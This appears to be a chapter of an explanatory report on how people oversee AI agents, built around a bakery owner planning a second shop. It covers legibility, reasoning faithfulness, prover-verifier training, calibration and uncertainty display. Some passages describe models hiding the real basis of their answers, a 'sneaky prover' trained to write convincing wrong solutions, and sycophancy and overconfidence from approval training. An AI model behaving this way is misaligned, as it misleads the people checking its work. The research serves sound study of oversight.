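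The forecast for the second shop has no such quick check, and no outsider knows her customers as well as she does. If she can't judge whether regulars would cross town for her bread, nobody else is likely to catch a mistake about that in the forecast. Programmers have the same problem when they approve an agent's code that the tests don't fully cover, so the gap in debugging is the most worrying of Shen and Tamkin's results.

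Beginners also need some skills that experts can let lapse, because beginners still have to build other skills on them. Liu and colleagues give fractions as an example, since students who never master them will struggle with algebra. An accountant who stops adding up columns by hand loses much less than a trainee who never learns what the columns mean.

As an AI's failures become rarer, people get less practice from dealing with them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a mathematical model of a firm whose workers take over when its AI fails, finds that workers need to make up for this by deliberately doing more of the task to keep their skill. In the model, this lowers the firm's output in the short run because the AI is better at the job. This is a reason to choose a few skills to maintain and let the others go.

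For the second shop, the owner might think through three questions herself: how many of her regulars would switch to the new shop, what she would do if the head baker left, and how many months of losses she could bear. She could write down a rough answer to each before opening the forecast, then ask the agent to explain any large difference. This might take an evening. The agent could do everything else, including the spreadsheet, and she would be prepared to discuss her customers with the loan officer.

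## Making the system's aims and reasoning readable

When the bakery owner asks the agent why its forecast differs from her own rough answer, she may not know what the agent was trying to work out, such as whether the new shop can pay for itself or whether two shops would earn more than one. Or she may know that but be unable to follow how the agent got its figure. Researchers use "legibility" for how easily a person can understand either the agent's aim or its reasoning. Legibility of aims has an exact definition, which comes from robotics.

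### Predictable and legible action

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. In handwriting, a diary in the writer's usual scrawl is predictable, while a note written carefully for someone else to read is legible.

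The most predictable movement is not the easiest to read when several goals are close together. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles side by side. The straight path is the most predictable, but for most of the way it could lead to either bottle. If the arm swings out to the right, its path is longer and less predictable, but a watcher can tell almost at once that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle.

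Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score a movement by the probability the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over time, with early moments counting for more. In steps instead of continuous time, the score is

legibility = sum of f(t) × P(true goal | movement up to t) ÷ sum of f(t)

where f(t) is the weight on moment t. Suppose there are three moments, with weights 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, the observer's probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. On the curved path, they are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

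- straight path: (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.57
- curved path: (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 6 = 0.86

By the last moment both paths are about equally clear, so nearly all the difference comes from the first two.

The probabilities come from a model of the observer, who expects the robot to move efficiently. She judges how much of a detour the movement so far would be on the way to each goal, and a goal's probability falls exponentially with the detour. Suppose the detour is 0.2 for the right-hand bottle and 1.2 for the left-hand one. If both bottles were equally likely at the start, the odds are now e^(1.2 − 0.2), or about 2.7 to 1, which gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 73 per cent.

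A robot that maximises this score exaggerates its movements, although nobody programmed it to. If its arm swings too wide, real observers start to think that the robot is broken or has a different goal, even though the score can keep rising. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the motion may depart from what people expect.

They also recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human reaching for an object. People who saw the legible version averaged 6.75 on a measure that combined speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for those who saw the predictable version and 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was small. More surprisingly, people didn't find HERB's straight reach any more predictable than its curved one. In a follow-up, five people each imagined a different path for it, and one chose theirs because HERB's hand looked big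 enough to knock over the other object. People have few settled expectations about an unfamiliar machine, and probably even fewer about software that works through their files.

### An agent that states its reading of the task

Suppose the owner asks an agent to "sort out the unit across town". The agent opens the lease, then her accounts, then a list of nearby rents. These steps could serve several aims, such as checking whether she can afford the unit, bargaining over the rent or getting ready to accept. Like someone watching the straight path, she can't tell from the log which aim the agent is pursuing.

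The agent can fix this by saying before its first step, "I'll check whether you can afford this unit, and I won't contact the landlord." This makes her more likely to understand its true aim at the start, when corrections are easiest. It also interrupts the work less than asking her to approve a plan, because the agent can carry on while she reads.

Agents have good reason to state the goals they have inferred, because models do misread people. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested how well models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families identified all of a person's goals in planning problems, including some the person had left out. In one set of problems, Qwen identified 88 per cent of all the goals and 75 per cent of the hidden ones. In another, Gemma identified 47 per cent of all the goals and 30 per cent of the hidden ones. Models also added goals that the person didn't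 have. The strongest current models might well do better, but both kinds of mistake are worth looking for. An added goal is easy to spot in a short statement, but a missing one is harder because the person has to notice what the agent left out.

A stated aim is also weaker evidence than a robot's path, because the path is part of the action, whereas an agent can state one aim and then do something else. Predictability helps because an owner who knows the aim knows roughly what should follow. If an agent that was checking affordability starts drafting an acceptance letter, she can tell that something has gone wrong.

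A person may not want everyone to be able to read her agent's aims. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) treat legibility as adjustable, from clear to deliberately ambiguous, and suggest that a robot may benefit from ambiguity when it faces an adversary. They tested this only in simulation, but the point applies to negotiation. A landlord who can tell from her agent's emails how keen she is will have less reason to lower the rent.

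### Showing what the system believes the person wants

An agent working for the owner has few aims of its own to reveal, so she needs to see its guess about her aims. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with robot arms for people with motor impairments. The person steers with a joystick or similar device while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them toward it. Because the person can't see the guess, they keep steering when the robot has guessed correctly, and notice too late when it has guessed wrong.

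The solution was for the robot to help in a way that shows the person which object it has inferred they want. At every moment, it favours movements that would be much more likely if the person were heading for that object than for the one most easily confused with it, as long as the movements also make progress. The robot takes over more of the steering when it is both confident in its inference and close to the object, and otherwise leaves more of it to the person.

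Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together. The program paused halfway so they could report whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. Another 15 people steered a real arm toward one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart.

| | Ordinary help | Legible help |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96–99% |
| Simulation: correctly named the target it had inferred | 54% | 96–99% |
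| Real arm: average steering effort | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| Real arm: time to reach the box | 9.9 seconds | 11.1 seconds |

With two targets, 54 per cent is barely better than chance. With the real arm, legible help cut effort by 27 per cent but made the task 12 per cent slower, a trade-off that most people who tire easily would probably accept. In the simulation, the stronger of two legibility settings was not significantly clearer than the moderate one, and some people found it too assertive.

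This method has most to offer when two targets are close together, but Liu and colleagues did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear movement should expose the mistake sooner, but a confident robot also holds more of the control, so the person may have to fight it. A software agent can avoid this problem by showing what it believes without taking more control. It might tell the owner, "You said in January that you want to grow, so I've listed the larger units first." She could then have corrected the outdated note before it reached the landlord.

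### Readable, faithful and useful reasoning

To judge whether the forecast is any good, the owner has to look at the system's reasoning as well as its aim. Many systems now display some of their reasoning. Displayed reasoning can have three separate virtues.

| Property | What it means | How to test it | How it could fail in the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | A person can follow it | Ask readers what it argues | The agent shows 200 lines of rough working |
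| Faithful | It is the reasoning that produced the answer | Change a factor it calls decisive and see whether the answer changes | The agent cites passing trade, but recommended opening because the owner sounded keen |
| Useful | It helps a person catch errors | Plant errors and see whether people find them | A clear and honest account leaves the source of the sales figure on page six |

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Suppose the model calculates the right loan repayment in a way nobody understands, then writes out a textbook calculation. The owner can check that calculation against the bank's figures, so it hardly matters whether the model used it. Faithfulness matters much more for a recommendation, because she can't verify it separately and needs to know what drove it.

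A common test of faithfulness is to slip a hint into the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Other studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of faithfulness in another. It also distinguishes being faithful from being easy to monitor, since a model can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor.

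*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes the test in the table. Researchers take the factors described as decisive in the displayed reasoning, change them in a new version of the question, and check whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. If the agent advises against the unit because of the rent, the owner can do a rough version of this test by asking again with a lower rent. She should use a new conversation, because in the old one the agent may stick to what it has already written.

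### Which steps made the difference

Even someone who reads every step may not be able to tell which ones mattered. Du and colleagues measured this by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning. They let it finish 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = P(same answer | starting after the step) − P(same answer | starting before it)

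In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps that looked almost the same, both raising the possibility that it had made an error. The first changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

Steps that shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up about 2 per cent of all steps in the smallest model's ordinary mode. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text. The best judge scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed on one set of problems, and about a sixth on another. Judges trained for the task got about halfway to that limit on the first set when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 per cent of the way when it was right, so it was hard to tell from the text which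 step had led to success.

The judges were language models, so this doesn't show that people would do as badly. But people don't seem to find it easy either. In a study of 50 people, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), readers often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from only 0.11 to 0.37, depending on how the reasoning was laid out.

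A model's written reasoning sometimes contains no step that affects its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories about people who had behaved badly, with and without a cue suggesting that the person was not in the wrong. At least one reasoning step made a real difference to the verdict in 58 per cent of responses without the cue, but in only 15 per cent with it. When the cue was present, the model's verdict matched it 95 per cent of the time. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most of these cases the verdict was settled before the reasoning began.

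Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses some steps the answer depends on. A step scores zero if the model would work out its sub-result correctly every time. The models that produced the reasoning were also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the problems were mathematical. Still, a product that had one model highlight the "key steps" in another's reasoning for the owner would be relying on something current judges do poorly.

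### Layouts people like and layouts that help

Lim and colleagues tested whether the layout of displayed reasoning helps people evaluate it. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept 27 problems where all six led to the right answer. They planted one error in some of the solutions. Participants, recruited through university classes, looked for errors in one problem, rated their trust in another, and chose a favourite format at the end.

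| Format | Chosen as favourite | Saw an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

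The plan format was the most popular, but people found little more than half the planted errors in it. Plain steps did best on both measures of checking, and people also rated them easiest to understand. A tidy plan may look as though someone has already checked it, or the headings may draw attention away from the arithmetic, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences diverge from what helps them, which seems right for the plan format. The case is weaker for the smaller-problems format. Participants most often named it as the best for locating errors, and they did find 90.5 per cent of the errors in it, though they also raised the most false alarms. Each person judged each format once in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent reflects only a handful of answers. The formats differed in length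 and wording as well as structure, so a better-written plan might have done better.

Agents usually present a plan followed by results, which is close to the popular format that did worst at revealing errors. This layout suits deciding what to do, but an owner checking a forecast may be better off with the plain sequence of steps that led to the number.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

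Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that others can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an influential early attempt from OpenAI, began with a problem caused by rewarding only right answers. A model trained this way on school maths got better at the maths, but its solutions became longer and eventually unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

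Their alternative trains two models against each other in rounds. The prover writes solutions, and a much weaker verifier judges whether they are right. In the main runs, the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
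3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (which Kirchner and colleagues call completeness) and reject every wrong one, however cleverly the sneaky prover writes it (soundness). Real models only approximate this. Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although only the small verifier, and no person, had judged solutions during training. This suggests that a weak model can stand in for a human reader, at least on school maths. Training went badly when the verifier was ten thousand times weaker than the prover or equally strong.

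The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60 per cent accuracy for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other model. One likely cause is that the model has to use the same text for its rough working and its finished proof. Working that helps the model reach the right answer may be hard for a reader to follow, and having to make it readable may make the model less accurate.

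Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the job of solving problems from the job of making the solutions checkable, and Kim and Lee did so. They first train a solver only to get answers right, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer. On school maths problems, the solver alone got 57.0 per cent right, the solver with a translator 56.9 per cent, and a prover trained in the older way 22.3 per cent.

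This removes the tax almost entirely, but Kim and Lee say the older method may have scored poorly partly because their version of it didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

Separating the translator from the solver also has a drawback. Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. That is a much weaker condition than giving the reasoning that produced the answer. The translator may write a neat argument that the solver never used, and when the solver is wrong, the translator has to argue for the wrong answer. The reader is then protected only by the quality of the checking. This is acceptable for a maths problem, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. It is less acceptable for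 advice about a second shop, where a separate model would be defending a conclusion it didn't reach rather than explaining how it was reached.

### When an explanation helps

A critic can object that most of this work will make systems more persuasive without making anyone a better judge, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the wrong answers that people often adopted came with short explanations. People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round, which shows that a model can learn to write errors that are harder to spot. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, people became no better at judging its solutions. Both prover tests with people were pilots with possible design flaws. Training on users' approval resembles the second test more than the full game, because it also rewards whatever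 the judge likes.

The best reply, from the five studies mentioned earlier, is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the answer easier than redoing the work. Lim and colleagues cite a related finding that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer. The effort of checking also accounts for much of the disagreement between experiments, since a solution to a school maths problem takes seconds to follow, while an explanation of a hard judgement may leave the reader with as much work as before.

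Suppose rebuilding the forecast would take the owner six hours. If the agent explains it in 12 fluent pages that take five hours to check, she will probably read the first page and trust the rest. If it lists four assumptions, each next to the matching figure from her current shop, she can check them in 20 minutes.

The reply has limits. People may not make a check even when it is easy, as the puzzles showed. The checks also cover only what the agent displays, so they won't reveal a missing assumption. And some claims have no easy check. Nobody can look up how many of her regulars would cross town, and putting three correct figures beside that guess may make it seem more reliable than it is. The agent would do better to mark it as a guess.

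For a forecast, the agent can go further and do the calculation in a spreadsheet. Because the formulas produce the number, the owner can see how it was calculated and change an assumption to see what happens. The agent can also test the assumptions for her and rank them by how much they alter the result. Suppose it forecasts sales of 310 loaves a day, and she needs 260 to break even. Replacing the station shop's sales per square metre with a figure for a quieter street lowers the forecast to 220, while a 10 per cent rise in the price of flour only raises the break-even point to 265. She should therefore spend her 20 minutes on the sales assumption. The spreadsheet can't show why the agent chose an assumption, so she should ask for the source of the one that matters most, which here is the station figure.

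## Showing uncertainty in a form people can use

The owner needs to know how likely the station figure is to be wrong, as well as where it came from. Suppose she asks the agent, "What would the smaller unit take at Christmas?" The agent may be unsure how much bread people on that street buy in December. It may also be unsure which unit she means, because one has less floor space and the other has a smaller kitchen. It may not know whether she wants to open on Christmas Eve while her father is ill.

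| Uncertainty about | In the bakery | Useful way to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | December sales at the new shop | A range or a probability, with the reason for the doubt |
| What she meant | Which unit is "the smaller" one | A question, or a precise statement of the reading the agent chose |
| What she would want | Whether to open on Christmas Eve | A question that sets out what each choice involves |

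An agent could put a probability on all three, but only the first number would be much use to her. She already knows which unit she meant, so she gains nothing from hearing that the agent is 60 per cent sure it was the one by the school. The agent can use that figure to decide whether to ask her. A probability that she would open on Christmas Eve is a forecast of a decision she may not have made yet. Combining the three into one number is worse, because if the agent is "70 per cent confident" that she should take the unit, she can't tell whether the uncertainty is about the sales, the address or her wishes.

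*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies uncertainty about what a person means, using a puzzle in which a person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI which pieces to place. Only the AI can see the 24 pieces, many of which look alike. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on only 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of instructions. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, errors rose from 0 to 77 per cent, and the models' estimates of their own uncertainty rose too. But when similar-looking pieces raised errors from 19 to 50 per cent, those estimates hardly changed. An agent may therefore detect that "the unit" is vague but miss that "the unit by the school" fits two addresses.

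### Calibration and the cost of checking

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

Showing uncertainty matters because people use confidence to decide what to check. Suppose checking a figure costs the owner 15, an error costs her 100, and the agent reports that it is 90 per cent confident in the figure.

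- If such answers are right 90 per cent of the time, trusting the figure costs her 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, so checking is a waste.
- If they are right only 70 per cent of the time, trusting it costs her 0.3 × 100 = 30, twice the price of a check.

The break-even point is 85 per cent if checking finds every error, and 70 per cent if it finds only half. If an error in the lease would cost 2,000, she should check unless the agent is right more than 99.25 per cent of the time, and few confidence figures are reliable enough to establish that.

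Calibration is not enough. An agent that gave every answer 70 per cent confidence and was right 70 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but she would have to check everything, at 15 an answer. If it instead gave half its answers 95 per cent and the other half 45 per cent, and was right that often, she could check only the second half, and her average cost would fall to 10. So she also needs the agent to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination.

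### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers can read confidence from those numbers. This is cheap, but many companies hide them, and a high probability may only mean that the wording was predictable. In the puzzle, the probabilities behind the AI's choices averaged 97 per cent, while 53 per cent of the choices were right. When Poelitz and colleagues separately asked for the chance that each piece was the intended one, the calibration error fell from 44 to 15 percentage points. (To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.)

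Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how closely the answers agree. This takes more computing, and it can miss an error the model makes every time. For example, an agent that always starts from the railway station figure would produce much the same forecast if asked ten times.

The model can also state its confidence as a number or express it through hedges such as "probably". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on short factual questions. To score the hedges, they trained a small program on people's ratings of how confident different phrases sound. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

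| Model | Hedges, ordinary prompt | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number | Agreement between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 34 | 29 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73 | 54 | 69 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | 20 | 49 | – |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 47 | 43 | – |

Agreement between answers was the best signal of uncertainty on average. Adding one instruction improved most models' hedges considerably, though it did almost nothing for GPT-5. Developers could therefore probably get better signals from most models with little effort.

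A model's stated confidence also depends on the conversation. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) had commercial models answer the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically across roles. A good score on a neutral test is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when talking with an owner who badly wants a second shop.

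### How well calibrated recent models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. In one task, models guessed the age at which someone would die and estimated the chance that their guess was close. On the hardest version, they put that chance at 34 per cent when it was about 10 per cent.

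For the bakery, this means a good record on daily bread forecasts, which are fairly easy, could make the agent's confidence about a second shop look more reliable than it is. The owner can look at the last 20 daily forecasts the agent called 90 per cent certain and count how many were right, but she has no such record for second shops.

The best models now do about as well as a person on some tests of stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave their confidence in each answer. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

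Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 per cent. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so this doesn't prove they were badly calibrated. A model that always stated 60 per cent confidence and was right 60 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.24. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was clearly overconfident.

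The gap between stated confidence and actual success is still very large on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. It gave an average chance of 62 per cent for the 87 problems that passed an audit, but solved nine of them, or 10 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the selection, because the problems with the highest estimates tend to be those whose estimates are too high. An agent that compares 40 empty units and recommends the one with the best forecast tends to overestimate for the same reason.

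The ranking was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems where it had put its confidence at 75 per cent or higher, but only 5 of the other 70. Someone could use confidence figures like these to decide what to check first, even without trusting the percentages themselves.

### Marks on words, links and whole answers

A forecast contains many claims, so a designer has to decide where to show the doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimate, and another saw a single number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. The fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded in red.

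| | No marks | Whole answer | Links between claims | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

\* Significantly different from no marks.

Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that such marks reassure people, perhaps because a few red words make the rest look safe. Figures for whole answers and for links between claims both made people less sure of their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less outside checking. They opened the AI's sources on 32 per cent of questions and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for people without marks. They may have assumed from the diagram that someone had already checked the answer.

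None of the displays improved accuracy. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each level also used a different layout, and the word-level figures came from word probabilities while the others came from stated confidence. The researchers also didn't correct the figures for overconfidence, to match what a product might show, so more accurate figures could work better.

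### How people read a confidence label

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. Some read "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Words are no clearer than figures. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent.

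The team then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose, with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or none of these. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. One wrong answer recommended a starting dose five times too high, and a 0.15-point difference in perceived accuracy does little to protect people from such a dangerous mistake.

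The type of indicator had only small effects before people learned whether the answer was right, so Warren and colleagues think such indicators may make little difference in practice. Once people knew, the type no longer affected their trust, but this matters little because an indicator is meant to help before then. Wrong answers lowered trust in the chatbot much more than right answers raised it, and confident errors lowered it most. However, the study measured ratings of a screenshot and didn't test whether people checked answers more.

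In a survey of 1,000 US users, nearly everyone said they verified AI answers at least sometimes. Looking elsewhere online was the most common method, and asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common. A label that links to a page where people can check the answer may therefore suit their habits better than one they have to take on trust.

### Hedging everything and saying nothing

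People may stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere, but there is little direct evidence on this. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short advisory texts with a standard disclaimer in different places or with none. Placement did not significantly change how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. But they rated that influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question may not have measured influence well. A few people took the warnings as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

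People also infer confidence from answers that leave out uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied heavily on answers whether confidence was stated explicitly or only implied by plain wording. It traced models' overconfidence to training on human feedback, because raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Developers who train models on approval may therefore remove hedges that users need.

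The two concerns conflict less when the agent hedges selectively. Suppose it gives the owner 100 figures, 10 of them wrong, with the same costs as before. She checks every figure it hedges and finds any errors among them, but trusts the rest.

| What the agent hedges | Figures checked | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% of wrong figures, 10% of right ones | 17 | 255 | 200 | 455 |
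| 30% of both | 30 | 450 | 700 | 1,150 |
| Everything | 100 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

Hedging the right figures cuts her costs by more than half, but hedging at random is worse than not hedging at all. In the last row, she would probably stop checking long before she reached the hundredth figure.

Poelitz and colleagues found much the same with real people. They showed 210 participants recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked how they would respond. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78 per cent of the wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge only where the piece was wrong. With these changes, participants accepted 36 per cent of the wrong placements and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones.

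The researchers knew the correct answers when they placed the hedges, so no real system could place them as well. When they used the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at flagging errors, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The precise description is easier for a real system to copy. If the agent writes "I used the unit at 14 Mill Street" rather than "I used the unit you mentioned", the owner can catch a mix-up even when the agent doesn't know it misunderstood her.

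### Pointing to something the person can check

Marking doubtful points may help readers more if the system also explains the doubt. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *U-Lens*, which marks doubtful points in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests a way to check it. Eighteen people used *U-Lens* on one text and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could make up to five checks on each text before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

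| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on points with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the points checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. Showing more about uncertainty therefore doesn't have to add mental work, provided the system also narrows down where to look. Eight people still found the explanations too long or repetitive.

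Along with the gains, the marks created a new risk that people would not check unmarked sentences. One participant said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way" they would verify it, though another spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed. The study scored the five checks but not the errors left in the rest of the text, so it doesn't show whether the final versions were more accurate. All the participants were between 18 and 26, and the study had no condition without marks.

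The most promising approach is therefore to flag only the uncertain figures, explain why each is uncertain, and tell the person what to do next. For the second shop, the agent might write, "For the sales figure, I assumed this street has as many passers-by as the station, but I have no count for it. You could get a rough count by spending an hour outside the unit on a Saturday morning." It can leave the loan repayments unmarked, because they come from a formula and the bank's stated rate. If it also gives a percentage, it should explain what the percentage means, such as the share of its past forecasts with that confidence that came within 10 per cent of actual sales.

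She can't look up some things, such as next year's flour price or whether a rival will open across the road. For those, a range is more useful than a warning, because she can ask whether the business would survive the bad end of it or whether the lease needs a break clause. She should also check an unmarked figure now and then. If several turn out to be wrong, the lack of a mark is little evidence that the others are right.

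## How a system learns what a person wants

The agent is uncertain about the owner as well as the figures, and it can learn about her from what she does. Suppose it proposes opening the bakery in the evenings and she turns the plan down. People use "learning from interaction" to mean any of three things that could happen next.

| Kind of learning | What changes | Whom it affects | In the bakery |
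|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a guess within a task | The agent's estimate of what she wants from this piece of work | Her, until the task ends | It leaves evening sales out of the forecast |
| Keeping a user model across tasks | What the system has stored about her | Her, until someone corrects it | It saves a note that she dislikes evening work |
| Retraining on people's reactions | The model itself | Everyone who uses the next version | Her thumbs-down joins millions of others in the training data |

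A wrong guess may waste a few minutes of the owner's time, but a wrong note can mislead the agent for months. Retraining draws on so many people that it teaches the model little about this owner in particular. It can also make a model sycophantic. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that because the training usually scores one reply at a time, it gives a model little reward for asking a question that would help later.

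### The assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person toward a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) called the idea cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in their paper of that name, and much of the later work builds on their definition. A person and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, a score that depends on what happens and on θ, which stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value of θ.

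The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals by watching them. It assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there, so it does not account for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this can lead to a worse result. In their example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would learn that she prefers staples but not by how much, so it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can tell that she values both and make 50 of each, worth 50. Sharing the reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either as a goal.

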